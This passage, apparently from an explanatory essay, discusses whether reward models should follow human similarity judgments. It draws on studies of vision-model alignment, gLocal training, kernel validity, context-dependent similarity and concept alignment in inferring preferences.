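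Sucholutsky and Griffiths found this pattern in the 491 models. They compared the models with more than 425,000 human similarity judgments and tested how well they learned new classes of images from 1 to 80 examples per class. The most aligned models did best, and the least aligned did better than those with average alignment. The results for robustness were similar. On natural photographs that most models misclassify, the five most aligned models by Pearson's correlation were right 60% of the time, the five closest to average alignment 10%, and the five least aligned 31%.

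The low-alignment arm of the U only weakly supports the theory. The theory puts the bottom of the U at 50% agreement on triplets, but the test measured each model's distance from the sample average. Model design may also explain part of the result, since all the models of one type, BEiT, had very low alignment and learned well from few examples. Alignment predicted about 20% of the variation in learning from a single example, and less for pictures of clothing and handwritten digits, which look different from the images used to measure alignment. A developer should therefore measure alignment on cases like those the reward model will score.

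### Training on human similarity

Changing a model's similarities is a stronger test than comparing models that differ in many ways. In *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023), Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues trained a linear transformation of pretrained image models' embeddings to predict people's odd-one-out choices. They also trained a second version, gLocal, with a penalty for changing which images are close together. The table gives results for one version of CLIP, a model trained on images and captions.

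| | Rank correlation with people | Nearest neighbours preserved | Accuracy from five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.36 | – | 67.7% |
| Trained on human choices only | 0.64 | 12% | 47.6% |
| gLocal | 0.64 | 76% | 69.9% |

Both transformations improved agreement with people equally on a separate human dataset, but their accuracies differ by 22 points, which makes them a real counterpart to models A and B. Three random objects rarely belong to the same narrow category, so odd-one-out choices mostly teach the model the broad arrangement of objects. Without the penalty, training on these choices disrupted the fine distinctions it already made.

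The gLocal version helped most when the test relied on broad categories. In one test, where the model learned a broad category from some of its members and then had to recognize others, it raised accuracy from 65.3% to 71.9%. On 100 narrower categories, accuracy rose only from 72.2% to 73.0%. When the researchers trained on choices that contradicted people's, performance stayed the same or fell, so the gains probably came from the information in people's choices. Models trained only to label images didn't improve consistently, perhaps because they lack the concepts people use to organize objects.

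A developer who collects similarity ratings for random pairs of actions risks the same damage. The reward model would learn from the ratings that thefts are similar to one another, but few of the rated pairs would be like the shaming and the shaving. The developer could add such pairs and penalize changes to neighbourhoods that already work.

### Is human similarity the right target?

A kernel gives each pair of items a single similarity score, but human judgments can depend on the order of comparison. People may find that a prank resembles a crime more than a crime resembles a prank. The psychologist Amos Tversky cited such asymmetries in 1977 as evidence against treating similarity as distance.

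Even symmetric ratings may not form a valid kernel. Suppose people rate borrowing a bicycle without asking as 0.9 similar both to borrowing it with permission and to stealing it, but rate borrowing with permission and stealing as only 0.1 similar to each other. No kernel with equal variances can have these values, because if two of the similarities are 0.9, the third must be at least 0.62. The matrix of ratings has a negative eigenvalue, $-0.22$.

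A common repair sets negative eigenvalues to zero and then rescales the variances to 1, which makes the similarities 0.76, 0.76 and 0.15. Two of the ratings change by 0.14, and nobody's judgment supports the new values. Another repair adds at least 0.22 to the diagonal, which has the same effect on predictions as assuming more noise.

Similarity also depends on context. Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, give the example of a dog, a canoe and a cart pulled by a horse. A model without context picks the dog as the odd one out, since the other two are vehicles. When a picture of a deer accompanies the three, people pick the canoe. Born and colleagues computed the similarity of images $i$ and $j$ in context $c$ as

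$$s_{ij\mid c}=(B_cx_i)\cdot(B_cx_j),$$

where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are embeddings and a network chooses the matrix $B_c$ from the context image. Each context thus gets its own valid kernel. This improved the prediction of people's choices by up to 15% over a model that ignored context, but it still assumes that similarity is symmetric.

Averaging similarity ratings can also produce a score that matches nobody's view. If half the raters compare actions by the harm they cause and half by their dishonesty, the first half might give a white lie and a fraud a similarity of 0.1 and the second half 0.9, for an average of 0.5. Sucholutsky and Griffiths warn that the average of a large group may not represent any of its members. Checking that the averaged kernel is valid won't reveal this problem, because an average of valid kernels is always valid.

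The most important objection for reward models is that two cases can be similar in general without being similar in value. Buying candy resembles stealing it in most respects but deserves a very different score, while forging a signature looks nothing like stealing candy but is also wrong. A reward model's kernel should reflect how the rewards of two cases vary together, which people don't necessarily consider when asked how similar the cases are. In the ten-value experiment, the same set of human similarity judgments worked well for morality but poorly for compassion and enjoyability.

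Asking people how morally similar two actions are would help with morality, but every other value would need its own ratings. One way to avoid collecting these separate ratings builds on a 1986 finding by the psychologist Robert Nosofsky that distances predict human judgments well if each dimension has a weight that depends on the context. In a reward model, this means giving each feature its own length scale. The developer could start from general human similarity and use the reward judgments to shorten the length scale for ownership, so that the model treats bought and stolen candy as less similar. This works only if ownership makes a difference in some of the judged cases.

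### Concepts behind the judgments

The judgments themselves can mislead a learner that doesn't know how the person understood the situation. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem for systems that infer rewards from behaviour. In its example, Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The only route to the bakery goes through an unlocked building, but Alice doesn't know she can go that way, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows about the route concludes that she prefers fast food.

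Suppose the observer watches Alice make three trips. On one, the bakery is plainly within reach, and she goes there. On the other two, she would have to cut through the building to get to the bakery, and she goes to the restaurant. Assume that she picks her favourite 90% of the time when she knows she can reach both places, and that the observer starts with even odds on which she prefers. An observer who assumes she knows about the route through the building ends up 90% sure she prefers the restaurant. One who gives even odds that she doesn't know about it ends up 83% sure she prefers the bakery. More trips of the same kind would make the first observer more confident of the wrong answer.

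Rane and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated mazes with shortcuts that some walkers didn't understand. A model that inferred only the reward was confidently wrong when the walker couldn't reach the preferred goal without a shortcut, while a model that also inferred what the walker understood was correct. They showed the same paths to 100 people, whose inferences were much closer to the second model's than to the first's. However, the researchers asked participants directly whether the walker understood the shortcuts, which may have prompted them to consider it.

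The paper also gives a bound on how much reward the simpler model can lose:

$$\frac{\gamma\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\times D.$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward in absolute value, $D$ measures the largest difference between how actions really work and how the person thinks they work, and $\gamma$ is now the discount factor, the weight on each step's reward relative to the step before. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $R_{\max}=1$, the bound is $90D$. The total discounted rewards of any two ways of acting can differ by at most 20, so the bound is uninformative once $D$ exceeds about 0.22. The bound allows a small misunderstanding to do a lot of harm, and in the mazes a small misunderstanding can reverse the inferred preference.

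Ratings of text raise the same problem. A rater who doesn't notice an invented citation may approve the answer, and a reward model trained as if the rater had noticed it will learn that invented citations are acceptable. If the model agreed perfectly with people about which answers are similar, it would then extend the mistaken approval to other answers with invented citations. The developer could ask raters what they checked, or give them the means to check citations.
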